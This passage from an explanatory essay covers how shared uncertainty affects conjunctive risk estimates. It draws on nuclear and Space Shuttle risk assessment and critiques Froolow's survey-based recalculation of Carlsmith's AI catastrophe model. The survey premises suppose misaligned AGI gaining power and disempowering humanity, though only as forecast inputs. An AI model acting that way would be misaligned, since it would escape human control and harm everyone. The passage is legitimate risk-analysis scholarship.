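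Wider ranges strengthen the effect. In the extreme case, the shared unknown determines the outcome of every step, with a 60% chance that all six are certain and a 40% chance that all six are impossible. The conjunctive model then gives a risk of 60% and the disjunctive one gives 40%. The number of steps no longer affects either estimate, because all the steps have the same outcome.

### Reaching the same answer by updating

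A forecaster can get 26.6% without any simulation by updating at each step. At the start, they think it equally likely that every step has a 90% probability or that every step has a 30% probability, so they give the first step 60%. That step is three times as likely under the 90% setting, so if it happens, the odds in favor of that setting rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a 75% probability. The probability of the second step is then 75% × 90% + 25% × 30% = 75%.

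| Step | Confidence in the high setting before the step | Probability of the step | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 88% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% |

The two methods always agree. If all six steps share an uncertain probability p, the updated probability of step k is E[pᵏ]/E[pᵏ⁻¹]. Multiplying these fractions cancels each numerator with the next denominator and leaves E[p⁶], the mean that the simulation estimates.

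The phrase "given the earlier steps" is therefore easy to misread. A forecaster asked for the probability of the fourth step given the first three might imagine that those three have happened, leave their other beliefs unchanged, and answer 60%. The chain rule uses the probability they would give after updating those beliefs as well, which is 88%. A forecaster who makes this mistake at every step gets an overall probability of 4.7%, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

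A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and count the shared unknown twice. Someone whose six figures are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% has already taken it into account, and would count it again by putting ranges around those figures that rise and fall together. Whether Carlsmith's 5% needs correcting for a shared unknown depends on how much he updated when estimating his later premises. He probably did at least some updating, since his 65% for the fourth premise took the earlier ones as given.

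Updating works the same way for safeguards. Each one that holds is evidence that the others are sound, so the chance that all six hold is 26.6% instead of 4.7%.

### Repeated exposure

The same reasoning applies to repeated dangers. Suppose developers deploy 20 AI systems, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the 5% is a known, independent risk for each system, the chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. But the danger may depend on a fact that applies to all 20, such as whether the standard training method produces systems that seek power.

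| Belief about the risk from each system | Average risk per system | Chance of at least one catastrophe among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 5% | 5% | 64% |
| 50% chance that it is 10% for all of them, otherwise zero | 5% | 44% |
| 10% chance that it is 50% for all of them, otherwise zero | 5% | 10% |
| 5% chance that it is 100% for all of them, otherwise zero | 5% | 5% |

In every row, the expected number of dangerous failures is one, assuming the world survives the first. In the third row, there is a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of about ten. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the other nine add nothing to the risk.

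The total risk falls because the systems share the uncertainty. If each system had an independent 10% chance of being the kind with a 50% risk, the total would be 64% again.

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, worked out how large this effect can be. They considered a piece of safety-critical equipment or software that must get through its whole working life without a single dangerous failure. On each of t occasions, or demands, it fails with the same unknown probability Q, whose mean is q. Its chance of surviving them all must lie between two limits:

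(1 − q)ᵗ ≤ chance of survival ≤ 1 − q

The lower limit holds because (1 − Q)ᵗ is a convex function of Q (its graph curves upwards), and the average value of a convex function is never below its value at the average input. The upper limit holds because surviving t demands is never more likely than surviving one. With q at 5% and t at 20, the chance of survival is between 36% and 95%. The first and last rows of the table show these two extremes.

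Treating the mean as the true value is therefore pessimistic for a system like this, sometimes by a wide margin. In one of their examples, a component with a well-established failure probability of 0.01% per demand has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. A second component has a mean failure probability of 1% per demand, but nearly all of that comes from a small chance that it always fails. Its chance of surviving 1,000 demands is close to 99%, so it is almost ten times less likely to fail in that period than the first component, even though its mean failure probability is a hundred times higher.

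Strigini and Wright also proved that, for a fixed mean, moving probability outwards in both directions always raises the chance of surviving more than one demand. Two distributions with the same mean and variance can still give different chances of survival, so comparing variances isn't enough to tell which of two systems is safer. They point out that when experts state too narrow a range, the system looks more dangerous than it is, and when they state too wide a range, it looks safer than it is. Regulators usually worry about ranges that are too narrow, but insisting on wide ranges out of caution would give them a more optimistic forecast.

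Each system that causes no catastrophe is also evidence that the training method is safe. In the third row of the table, suppose the first five systems cause no catastrophe. The chance that the training method is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.3%, and the risk from the sixth system falls from 5% to under 0.2%. A forecaster who was certain that each system carried a 5% risk would still put the risk from the sixth at 5%. The lower estimate depends on the later systems being like the earlier ones. If each new system is more capable than the last, five safe deployments are much weaker evidence about the sixth.

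Some accidents require several failures together and also have many chances to happen. For example, an accident might require two valves to fail at once, each with a 5% chance of failing when needed. If the 5% is known and the valves fail independently, both fail on 0.25% of demands, which gives a 4.9% risk over 20 demands. If there is instead a 10% chance that both valves are a type that fails half the time, and a 90% chance that they never fail, the risk is about 10%, or about twice as high. But over 1,000 demands, the known 5% gives a risk of 92%, while the shared uncertainty still gives about 10%. The shared uncertainty gives the higher risk up to about 42 demands and the lower risk beyond that.

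The shared unknown mainly makes the two valves more likely to fail together when there are few demands, but when there are many, it mostly concentrates the failures in a scenario that probably isn't the real one. Strigini and Wright show that no general rule holds for such pairs, and that using mean values can make the system look either too safe or too dangerous. Both effects occur in a model where many AI systems must each pass through several steps to cause a catastrophe, so the direction of the overall effect depends on the numbers.

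### When nobody knows how the events are linked

Sometimes a modeller has a separate overall probability for each event and no idea how the events are related. The answer can then be anywhere between the limits that the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935, which George Boole had partly anticipated in the nineteenth century. For two events with probabilities a and b, they are:

- AND: at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of a and b
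- OR: at least the larger of a and b, and at most a + b (or 100%, if that is higher)

AND reaches its upper limit when the less likely event never happens without the other, and its lower limit when the two events overlap as little as possible. For example, if a is 80% and b is 60%, A doesn't happen 20% of the time and B doesn't happen 40% of the time. At least one of them is therefore missing at most 60% of the time, so both happen at least 40% of the time.

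Ferson and colleagues illustrate the idea with overlapping circles whose areas are 29% and 22% of a square.

| Probabilities of the two events | Both, if independent | Both, link unknown | At least one, if independent | At least one, link unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% and 22% | 6.4% | 0% to 22% | 44.6% | 29% to 51% |
| 80% and 60% | 48% | 40% to 60% | 92% | 80% to 100% |

They warn against assuming independence just because nobody has data on how the events are linked. The bounds show how far the true probability could be from the one calculated under that assumption. For n events, the chance that all of them happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smallest probability. The chance that at least one happens is at least the largest probability and at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

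The three conditions in Soares's sketch, at 50%, 75% and 60%, gave a 22.5% chance of survival when treated as conditional probabilities. If each figure is instead the overall probability of its condition, and nobody knows how the conditions are linked, the chance could be anything from zero to 50%. For 20 systems with an overall risk of 5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 5% and 100%, depending on how their risks are linked. It would be 100% if exactly one of the 20 were certain to cause a catastrophe and each was equally likely to be that one.

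Partial knowledge of the link narrows the range. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues describe it with a correlation coefficient, ρ, and calculate the chance of both events as

ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The probabilities of the two events limit the values ρ can take. With probabilities of 30% and 20%, a correlation of −1 would give a −12% chance that both happen, which is impossible. The correlation for this pair can only be between about −0.33 and 0.76, and those two values give Fréchet's limits of 0% and 20%. The method also accepts ranges for the inputs. If one event has a probability of 20% to 30%, the other 45% to 50%, and the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.4, the chance that both happen is between 5% and 24%. With no information about the correlation, the range would be 0% to 30%.

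## How do nuclear and space engineers handle uncertain fault trees?

Engineers have put ranges on fault tree inputs for about fifty years, long enough to compare some of their results with real accidents. Nuclear regulators in the United States now judge a plant by the mean of its risk distribution, and they expect analysts to account for unknowns that several inputs share. Regulators adopted some of these rules in response to mistakes in a famous early study.

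### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. A PRA estimates accident probabilities from failure data, fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts with one failure and branches forward through what could happen next. The engineer Norman Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought the true figure could be up to five times higher or lower.

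They had to calculate the number because there was so little operating experience. Even three years later, the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. That record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, so the much lower estimate of 1 in 20,000 depended on the model.

Attempts to estimate accident probabilities before the Reactor Safety Study had given very inconsistent results. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes an official who worried beforehand: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the finished study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

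A year later, the panel endorsed fault trees as a method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The study team had ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised the estimate, and had handled shared causes of failure badly, which lowered it. They had also analysed only two reactors in detail before extending the results to about a hundred, some of which lacked an automatic pump trip that made one route to a core melt ten times less likely.

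The panel was sure that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". It considered a factor of five too small but didn't have time to work out a better one. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study overstated the risk, with a mean most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

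### One in a billion

The panel's most precise criticism concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down when they slide into the core. The study team wanted to estimate the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts, but if 1% of single failures come from a cause that disables every rod, all three fail once in a million.

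The team didn't know which model was right, so they took the geometric mean of the two answers and got one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The probability of the accident is the average of the two models' answers, weighted by the chance that each model is correct. With equal weights that gives one in two million, or 500 times the study's figure. To get one in a billion this way, the team would have needed to put the chance of a shared cause at about one in a thousand. That in effect meant being almost certain that the rods fail independently, which nothing in their data supported. With so little known, Lewis and colleagues would have preferred bounds to any single number.

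Some evidence came from whole shutdown systems. During a test, operators of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system inoperable, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would not work when needed is about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

The study team also summarised their distributions with medians, which many readers mistook for means. The panel treated this as a failure of explanation, since anyone who knows a distribution's shape and width can calculate the mean from the median. But the result depends heavily on the width. If a lognormal distribution's 95th percentile is 5 times its median, its mean is about 1.6 times the median. If the 95th percentile is 20 times the median, the mean is more than 5 times the median. So for a given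 median, analysts who understate the range also understate the mean.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, the only part most policymakers had read. The panel had more confidence in the study's ranking of accidents than in its absolute probabilities. The ranking had already prompted repairs to a troublesome valve. It also identified small leaks and operator errors as important sources of risk, but the panel complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities accordingly. Two months after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

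### Sampling the experts

The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The NRC published a draft in April 1989 and, having learned from the poor review of the previous study, commissioned a peer review of it. It published the final version in 1990.

Much of the uncertainty was about events nobody had seen, such as whether molten fuel would break through the containment building. The NRC recruited panels of experts, who each gave a probability distribution for the quantities they knew about. Analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights and used Latin hypercube sampling to draw complete sets of inputs. They ran each set through the whole chain from the first failure to the release of radiation. Where experts favoured different physical models, analysts used each model in a share of runs proportional to its support.

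This method gives weight to every expert's view, whereas the geometric mean in the 1975 study gave almost none to the pessimistic model of the control rods. If one expert in five thinks a containment failure is likely, about a fifth of the runs reflect that view, and those runs can account for most of the mean. For internal failures at the Surry plant in Virginia, the study using this method reported a median core damage frequency of 2.3 per 100,000 reactor-years and a mean of 4.0. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the figures were 1.2 and 4.0 per million. Using the mean instead of the median therefore raised the estimate by a factor of 1.7 at Surry and more than 3 at Grand Gulf.

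### What the NRC requires now

Two documents set out current American practice. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009) explains how to analyse uncertainty, and its 2017 revision was still the latest in August 2026. The NRC's *RG 1.174*, a regulatory guide, applies when a plant's owner asks for a licence change that would raise the risk. The owner must estimate the increase in core damage frequency.

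| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radiation are ten times stricter. NRC staff treat all these limits as approximate and weigh the numbers together with engineering arguments.

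The NRC set its safety goals with means in mind, so mean estimates are the ones that matter. It notes that in typical plant models the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is then about 1.7 to 4 times the median. A plant with a median core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 could therefore have a mean above the 1 in 10,000 limit.

Analysts also have to account for state-of-knowledge correlation, preferably by including it in the Monte Carlo run described earlier. An owner can leave it out only by showing that it would not affect the decision, for instance because most of the important accident scenarios don't contain two events that rely on the same estimate. The NRC notes that showing this can take more work than including the correlation.

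In the NRC's version of the two-valve example, ignoring the correlation underestimates the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance by a factor of 50. In large models, software usually discards combinations of failures whose frequency falls below some cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. If it calculates those frequencies without the correlation, it can discard combinations that should have been kept, and later sampling will not include them.

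### One pump or two?

The rules for structural uncertainty are looser. The NRC divides it into model uncertainty, where experts disagree about how to represent something, and completeness uncertainty, which concerns what the model leaves out.

One of its examples illustrates the difference between conjunctive and disjunctive models. Engineers may not know whether a reactor needs one pump or two to stay cool in a particular accident. If one is enough, cooling fails only when both pumps fail, which is an AND gate. If the reactor needs both, cooling fails when either pump fails, which is an OR gate. If each pump independently fails 1% of the time, the chance of losing cooling is 0.01% with the AND gate and 1.99% with the OR gate. No sensible uncertainty range around the 1% would account for a difference that large.

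An analyst who thinks the two gates equally likely could average the answers and report 1%. The NRC accepts this kind of weighting, but analysts rarely use it outside NUREG-1150 and studies of earthquake hazard. They usually pick one model, then rerun the calculation with the alternatives to see whether the decision would change. The NRC asks them to try only reasonable alternatives, meaning those that the technical community broadly accepts and that have at least as sound a technical basis as the original assumption. For some questions, engineers have settled on a "consensus model", which has a published basis, has been peer reviewed and is widely used.

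When analysts know that a model is missing something, they can extend the model, restrict the proposed change so that it doesn't touch the missing part, or do a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome at the highest credible frequency. For example, they might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there. If the total still meets the limit, they don't need a better model of fires. The NRC warns that such pessimistic estimates are poor guides to priorities, because they exaggerate the importance of whatever they cover.

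Bounding doesn't work for accidents nobody has thought of. Lewis and colleagues had argued that a fault tree can never be complete in the mathematical sense, and the NRC says the size of what is missing is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine. The models also leave out some known influences, such as how well an organisation is run, because there is no method for including them. The NRC deals with these gaps by requiring safety margins and defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection that should still help if an unforeseen failure defeats one of them. It does not add a standard percentage to the calculated risk.

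### Common-cause failure and the limits of redundancy

Backup equipment protects a plant much less if the same event can disable all of it. The simplest standard way to quantify this is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s. It divides each component's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fraction β of failures come from a shared cause that disables every component of the group, and the rest are independent. With n components, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

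βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose each pump fails 1% of the time and β is 10%, a value analysts have often used when they lacked data for a particular plant.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second pump cuts the risk about ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and the third and fourth add almost nothing. Once there are two pumps, reducing the shared causes of failure helps much more than adding pumps. Cutting β to 5%, perhaps by buying the pumps from different makers and putting them in separate rooms, lowers the risk for two pumps by 45%.

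The pessimistic control-rod model in the 1975 study was a beta-factor model with β set to 1%. Such models are weak because they assume that every shared cause disables the whole group of components, and later versions allow a shared cause to disable only some of them. Engineers need records of past failures to set the fractions in all of these models.

Analysts still have to include state-of-knowledge correlation separately, since it can cover more components than a common-cause group. The NRC explains that a common-cause group might contain the pumps of one system, while every pump of that type in the plant might share a failure estimate.

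### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle provides a stricter test of risk estimates, because it flew 135 times and NASA lost two vehicles and their crews. *Challenger* broke apart during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the first Space Shuttle accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also cited a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25.

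The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight had been right. Two losses in 135 flights are still compatible with an average risk per flight anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

NASA commissioned full risk assessments of the Space Shuttle after *Challenger*, and one from 1995 put the risk at 1 in 145 per flight. Near the end of the programme, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA applied the final risk model to earlier flights, using the vehicle's design at the time and the lessons of thirty years of flying. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), they estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. They also found that flying more did not by itself reduce the risk, which hardly changed over the first 25 flights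 and fell mainly after the two accidents, when NASA fixed the problems that had caused them.

If the early risk really was 1 in 10, NASA had an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the retrospective figure may be somewhat too high. Even if the risk was 1 in 20, the managers' estimate would have been too low by a factor of 5,000.

The accidents suggest that this error came more from bad numbers for scenarios people had listed than from scenarios they had missed. Hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings in the booster joints on several flights before *Challenger*, and NASA had listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Each joint had two rings, but the cold on launch day stiffened both, so this was also a common-cause failure. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the orbiter since the first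 flight. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck modelled how debris could destroy a Shuttle by damaging its heat-resistant tiles. But the foam that fatally damaged *Columbia* hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing, so part of that scenario was missing from their model.

Two accidents are too few to turn this into percentages. The distinction between leaving out a risk and rating it too low is also blurry, because analysts leave a scenario out of a model when they think it is too unlikely to matter. The 1995 risk estimate was lower than the final model's 1 in 90, even though NASA had made the vehicle safer in between. The earlier team must have left out some risks or rated them too low, but the totals alone don't show which.

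NASA's *System Safety Handbook* asks project teams to leave a margin for "unknown and underappreciated" risks. For example, if the limit for losing a crew is 1 in 200 flights and the team reserves half of that for such risks, the modelled risk has to be below 1 in 400. In 2016, Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett proposed guidelines for the size of the margin, based on sixty years of experience with spacecraft, reactors, aircraft and human error. A team starting from the Shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would have needed to multiply it by ten to match NASA's later estimate for the early flights.

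### The record of nuclear reactors

Power reactors have had fewer accidents relative to their operating time, so their record is weaker evidence of the true accident rate. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. If the 1975 study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were correct, the probability of exactly one melt in 4,000 reactor-years would be 16%. If the true rate were ten times higher, it would be 27%, so the American record is not enough to tell which rate is correct.

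The worldwide record is worse. By March 2011, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number was 0.7, but five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the melts were independent, the chance of five or more at that rate would be about 0.1%. But the three at Fukushima had one cause, a tsunami that flooded the site and disabled nearly all its emergency generators. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, and the chance of three or more is about 4%.

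So the study's figure looks too low for the world's reactors, though by how much depends on how one counts. Rasmussen's team set out to model American plants, and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design. The tsunami also shows why the nuclear industry worries about external hazards. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had already doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the total.

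### What carries over to AI

Several of these practices need no failure data, so someone modelling an AI catastrophe can adopt them directly. They can report a mean and label it as one. They can take a weighted average of the answers from rival models, which avoids the control-rod mistake. They can also ask which unknowns affect several inputs. *Uncertainty Analysis of Large Risk Assessment Models* (Cheng, 2009) develops a structured way to ask experts about these shared unknowns, by identifying the factors behind each input and how far different inputs share them. In two case studies for Britain's railways, the experts felt confident making the judgements the method required.

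Analysts can also bound the risk that a model leaves out. Carlsmith's model treats the 13% of worlds where building advanced AI is feasible but incentives are weak as entirely safe. In the worst case, all of them end in catastrophe, which would raise his original 5% to 18%, but that bound is too loose to be useful. A less extreme assumption is that his last four premises are as likely in those worlds as in the ones with strong incentives. This adds 1.3 percentage points, close to the one or two that Carlsmith guessed he should add for routes outside his premises.

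An allowance for unknown risks is harder to apply to AI models. Engineers add one because their fault trees omit routes to an accident, so correcting the omission can only raise the risk estimate. The same holds for Carlsmith's model. In Soares's model, the missing routes lead to survival, so an allowance for them would lower the estimate. NASA could estimate its allowance from the histories of earlier vehicles, but there is no comparable set of past AI catastrophes.

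Failure data also support most of the numbers in a nuclear PRA, keeping the input ranges fairly narrow and providing values for β. Even for new reactor designs, analysts can use records from similar equipment in other industries, although the NRC expects the uncertainty to be larger. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement for individual steps when the experts had experience of similar events. They thought it could lead to very large errors where there was no experience at all, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Most of Carlsmith's premises also concern events with which nobody has experience. For parts of a reactor with too little data, Lewis and colleagues recommended using fault trees to map the possible routes to failure and stating bounds, without pressure to produce a single number.

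Rocket engineers sometimes avoid the problem by starting from the whole vehicle. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, notes that one can defend a range of 1% to 10% for the chance that a typical large American launch vehicle fails on a given mission, but that a range for one of its valves or circuit boards is much harder to justify. The safety officer whose figures Feynman cited had reasoned the same way. AI forecasters have no fleet of advanced AI systems from which to take an overall rate, so they lack good data on both the whole system and its parts.

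Guarro also shows that assuming ignorance about a system's components is different from assuming ignorance about the system as a whole. Suppose a system fails if either of two components fails, and in ten tests one component fails once and the other never does. If an analyst starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each component, the mean risk for the system after the tests is 24%. If the analyst instead makes that assumption about the system as a whole, the same tests give 17%. The results differ because the first assumption implies a mean system risk of 75% before any tests, while the second implies 50%.

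The gap widens as the number of steps grows. Someone who claims to know nothing about six independent steps, and so gives each a mean probability of 50%, is committed to a risk of 1.6% if catastrophe requires all six, or 98.4% if survival does.

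## Does adding uncertainty show that AI risk is lower than estimated?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a health economist writing as Froolow argued that adding uncertainty shows AI risk is lower than estimated. Froolow surveyed people interested in AI risk, and multiplying their average answers to six questions gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. Allowing for uncertainty about each step reduced the estimate to 1.6%. This drop depends on an unusual kind of average. Using ordinary means on the same survey gives about 9.7%, with or without the uncertainty.

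The method came from a paper about extraterrestrial life, where allowing for uncertainty really does change the answer.

### Why the galaxy could be empty

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should produce many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

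People often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: how fast stars form, how many have planets, how many of those planets could support life, how often life starts, how often it becomes intelligent, how often intelligent life becomes detectable, and how long it stays detectable. Most users use a single best guess for each factor. Nearly two thirds of the published estimates are above 100.

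*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each uncertain factor. In its toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time.

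The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the values are drawn independently and each has a mean of 0.1. But the median is only about 9, and a quarter of the sets of values give an expected number below one. If a set gives an expected number N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^−N, which is 90% when N is 0.1, 37% when N is 1, and practically zero whether N is 100 or 100 million. The sets with very high N therefore keep the average up but barely reduce the overall chance that the galaxy is empty.

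Sandberg and colleagues represented the uncertainty in the real Drake equation in two ways. In the first, they collected published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, and multiplied them. They repeated this many times to produce what they called synthetic point estimates, most of which combine the views of several researchers. In the second, they chose the ranges themselves.

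| Source of the ranges | Mean number of civilisations | Median | Chance that the expected number is below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, mixed at random | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| The authors' own judgement | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

The second probability is higher mainly because they thought other researchers were far too confident about how often life starts, so they gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The software company Lumina rebuilt the model and got 48% instead of 52%. Lumina considered the range for the origin of life implausibly wide, but narrower assumptions still left a 17% to 23% chance that we are alone, even though the mean number of civilisations was several million.

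Scott Alexander gave a simpler example in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018). Suppose God flipped a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations if it came up heads and none if it came up tails. The average is 5 billion, but finding no aliens would be unsurprising, since it would mean the coin had come up tails.

### Froolow's 5,000 forecasts

Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe also multiplies several very uncertain numbers, so Froolow applied the same method to it. Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at 15% if someone builds one. The Future Fund had said that a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans.

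Froolow left out Carlsmith's first premise because the contest took AGI as given. The survey also separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. The 42 respondents came from three online communities that often discuss AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the rows above | Average answer |
|---|---|
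| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks worth deploying | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| An AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
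| All six (product) | 18.7% |

When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

Froolow then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts by computer. Each forecast was the product of six answers, one to each question, each from a respondent picked separately at random. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher. Their mean was about 9.65%.

The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. Calculating it means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. Extreme estimates affect this mean more than they affect an ordinary mean. For example, for forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, the ordinary mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3%.

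Froolow explained the low result by noting that high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% wouldn't raise the product. This is why most of the forecasts are low, though a few high ones raise the mean.

When Froolow used only the self-described experts' estimates, or adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the forecasts were below 3%. Merging the six steps into four barely changed the geometric mean of odds. When Froolow varied Carlsmith's own numbers by no more than 1%, the effect disappeared, as expected if the spread of the inputs causes it. These checks support the claim that the distribution is lopsided, but they don't show which average represents the risk.

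### Two averages and two orders

The averages in the survey table are also geometric means of odds, which makes the 18.7% a poor starting point for the comparison. If three people put the probability of a step at 20%, 90% and 99%, the ordinary mean is 70%, but the geometric mean of odds is 86%, because the 99% answer has odds of 99 to 1 and raises the result a lot. Averaging six questions this way and multiplying the results gives a much higher overall probability than multiplying the ordinary means.

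A commenter on the essay asked what multiplying the ordinary means would give. Froolow calculated 9.74%, close to the 9.65% mean of the synthetic forecasts. The two figures must be close because the computer picks the answer to each question independently, so the earlier rule for the mean of a product applies. The small difference comes from the random draws and from questions that some people skipped.

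With the geometric mean of odds, the order of averaging and multiplying matters. Averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the averages gives 18.7%, while multiplying first and then averaging the resulting forecasts gives 1.6%. The difference between these figures depends on the choice of this average, though Froolow presented it as the effect of ignoring uncertainty.

Another commenter showed that 1.6% can't be the overall chance of catastrophe if the forecasts describe the worlds we might be in. Of the 5,000 forecasts, 7.6% put the risk above 35%. Those alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the overall chance.

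Froolow replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, though he didn't think the choice was worth arguing about. He said the main point was to look at the whole distribution instead of any single number. There is a separate dispute about which average makes the best betting odds, but when the forecasts represent possible levels of risk, only the ordinary mean gives the overall probability of catastrophe.

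In the same discussion, Froolow said that most respondents were wrong because they had given single probabilities when they were uncertain. But someone's single probability should already be the mean of their range, so replacing it with the range gives no reason to lower the total risk estimate.

### Keeping each person's answers together

The synthetic forecasts mix answers from different people, so the answers of a respondent who was pessimistic about every step may never appear together in one forecast. A commenter suggested multiplying each person's own six answers and comparing the results.

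| How the answers are combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each question, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, then average the products | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the products | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together, instead of mixing answers from different people, raises the mean risk estimate from 9.65% to 17.3%. People who gave high answers to some questions must have tended to give high answers to others, and mixing removed that correlation. In a conjunctive model, positive covariance between the answers increases the mean estimate.

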